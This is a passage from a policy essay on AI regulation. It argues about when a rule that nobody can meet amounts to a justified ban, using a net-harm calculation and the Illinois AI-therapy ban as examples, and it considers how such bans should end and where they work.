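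### When the rule is meant to stop the product

Some people would object that a duty nobody can meet isn't necessarily a mistake. If a product might kill thousands of people, a legislature may want it off the market until someone shows that it is safe. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine before it passes its trials, and few people think the law is badly designed because some medicines never reach pharmacies.

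Leaving such a market is a form of compliance, as it was for Ash in Illinois, so the regulator gains little by asking whether the firm is bluffing. It should instead ask whether the ban is justified, given the product's dangers and benefits.

The threshold also changes, because *H* has to be a net figure. Keeping an unmeetable rule prevents the product's harms as well as its benefits. If the product would bring benefits worth 6 under a weaker rule but cause expected harm worth 10, *H* would be −4. The regulator would then be right to insist on the rule even if it were certain that no firm could comply, because the public would be better off without the product.

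This argument can excuse almost any badly drafted rule, so legislators should have to say beforehand that they intend a ban, as Illinois did for AI therapy. If a legislature describes a ban as a safety requirement, firms will waste money trying to comply and the public won't get to debate the real choice. Officials may also be tempted to call a rule precautionary only after they find that nobody can meet it.

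A ban that lasts until a product is shown to be safe also needs a way to end. The law should specify what evidence would be enough, who will judge it and how long they may take. Nobody can prove that harm can never happen, so a law that requires such proof is a permanent ban. The FDA's unsettled evidence requirements worked much like a ban on generative chatbots that make medical claims, although nobody seems to have decided to ban them.

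Even a justified ban protects people only if withdrawing the product from the jurisdiction removes the danger there. When a company withdraws a therapy chatbot from Illinois, people there are no longer exposed to its advice. But if a model could help someone release a dangerous virus, withdrawing it from California would do little to protect Californians if the developer still sold it in Texas.
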